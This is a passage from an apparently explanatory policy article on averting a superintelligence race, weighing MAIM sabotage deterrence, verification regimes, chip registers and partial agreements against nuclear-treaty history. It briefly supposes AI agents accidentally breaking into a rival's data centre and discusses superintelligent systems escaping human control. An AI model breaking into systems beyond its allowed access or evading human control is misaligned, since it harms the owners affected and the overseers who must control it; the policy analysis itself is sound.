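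Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without certainty or perfectly clear limits, and that foreign intelligence agencies could learn a great deal about a large AI project. The second claim is plausible for a project with thousands of employees and an enormous data centre, but less so for a small team that secretly uses part of a commercial one.

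A government could also reduce the danger of war by corrupting a training run instead of bombing a building. But quiet sabotage would deter less, because the victim might mistake it for a software fault and start again. Conversely, if one country's AI agents broke into the other's data centre by accident, the owner might mistake it for the start of a sabotage campaign, and the incident channel would then be valuable.

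*Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends greater transparency, including AI-assisted inspections, so that governments don't attack because of a false alarm. MAIM therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a verification-based agreement. Under MAIM, however, a government that discovers a violation threatens to destroy its rival's project instead of restarting its own.

MAIM also offers little protection if rival countries build more powerful systems at about the same pace. Threats of sabotage might stop one country from building superintelligence alone, but when neither has made a bid for dominance, neither has a reason to attack. Both could then build systems that people can't control. Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were, VOA reported.

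### Beginning with partial measures

Governments could start with what they can already agree on and use that agreement to build the ability to verify more. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement with China could be a foundation for later cooperation. Baker's history of nuclear inspections supports her view, since the strongest inspection systems followed weaker ones.

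Much of the preparation doesn't need a treaty. Scher and Thiergart want work to begin early on tracking chips, protecting models from theft and building computing facilities that rivals could both trust. They think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Many of these tools would also help a government enforce rules on its own companies, so it could test them at home first. Auditors in Illinois would learn how to examine a frontier laboratory, and a legal duty to report incidents would provide information to share through the channel to Beijing.

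Some partial measures would be much more useful to inspectors than others. A register of the owner and location of every AI chip would help with almost any later treaty, whereas the spoken agreement on military AI would not.

The objection to partial measures is that they may use up the time available. Harack and colleagues estimated that verification would take five years of serious effort, so work that began in January 2027 would finish around the start of 2032. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it. Leaders can also point to an accord or a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the problem, which makes it easier to put off harder decisions.

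Something like this happened after the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. The treaty calmed much of the public alarm about radioactive fallout, and the United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more tests underground than they had in total before the treaty. Governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The delay gave scientists time to learn how to detect underground explosions, but in AI the amount to inspect would grow much faster. At the rate Gan assumes, inspectors would have sixteen times as much compute to account for after two years of preliminary talks.
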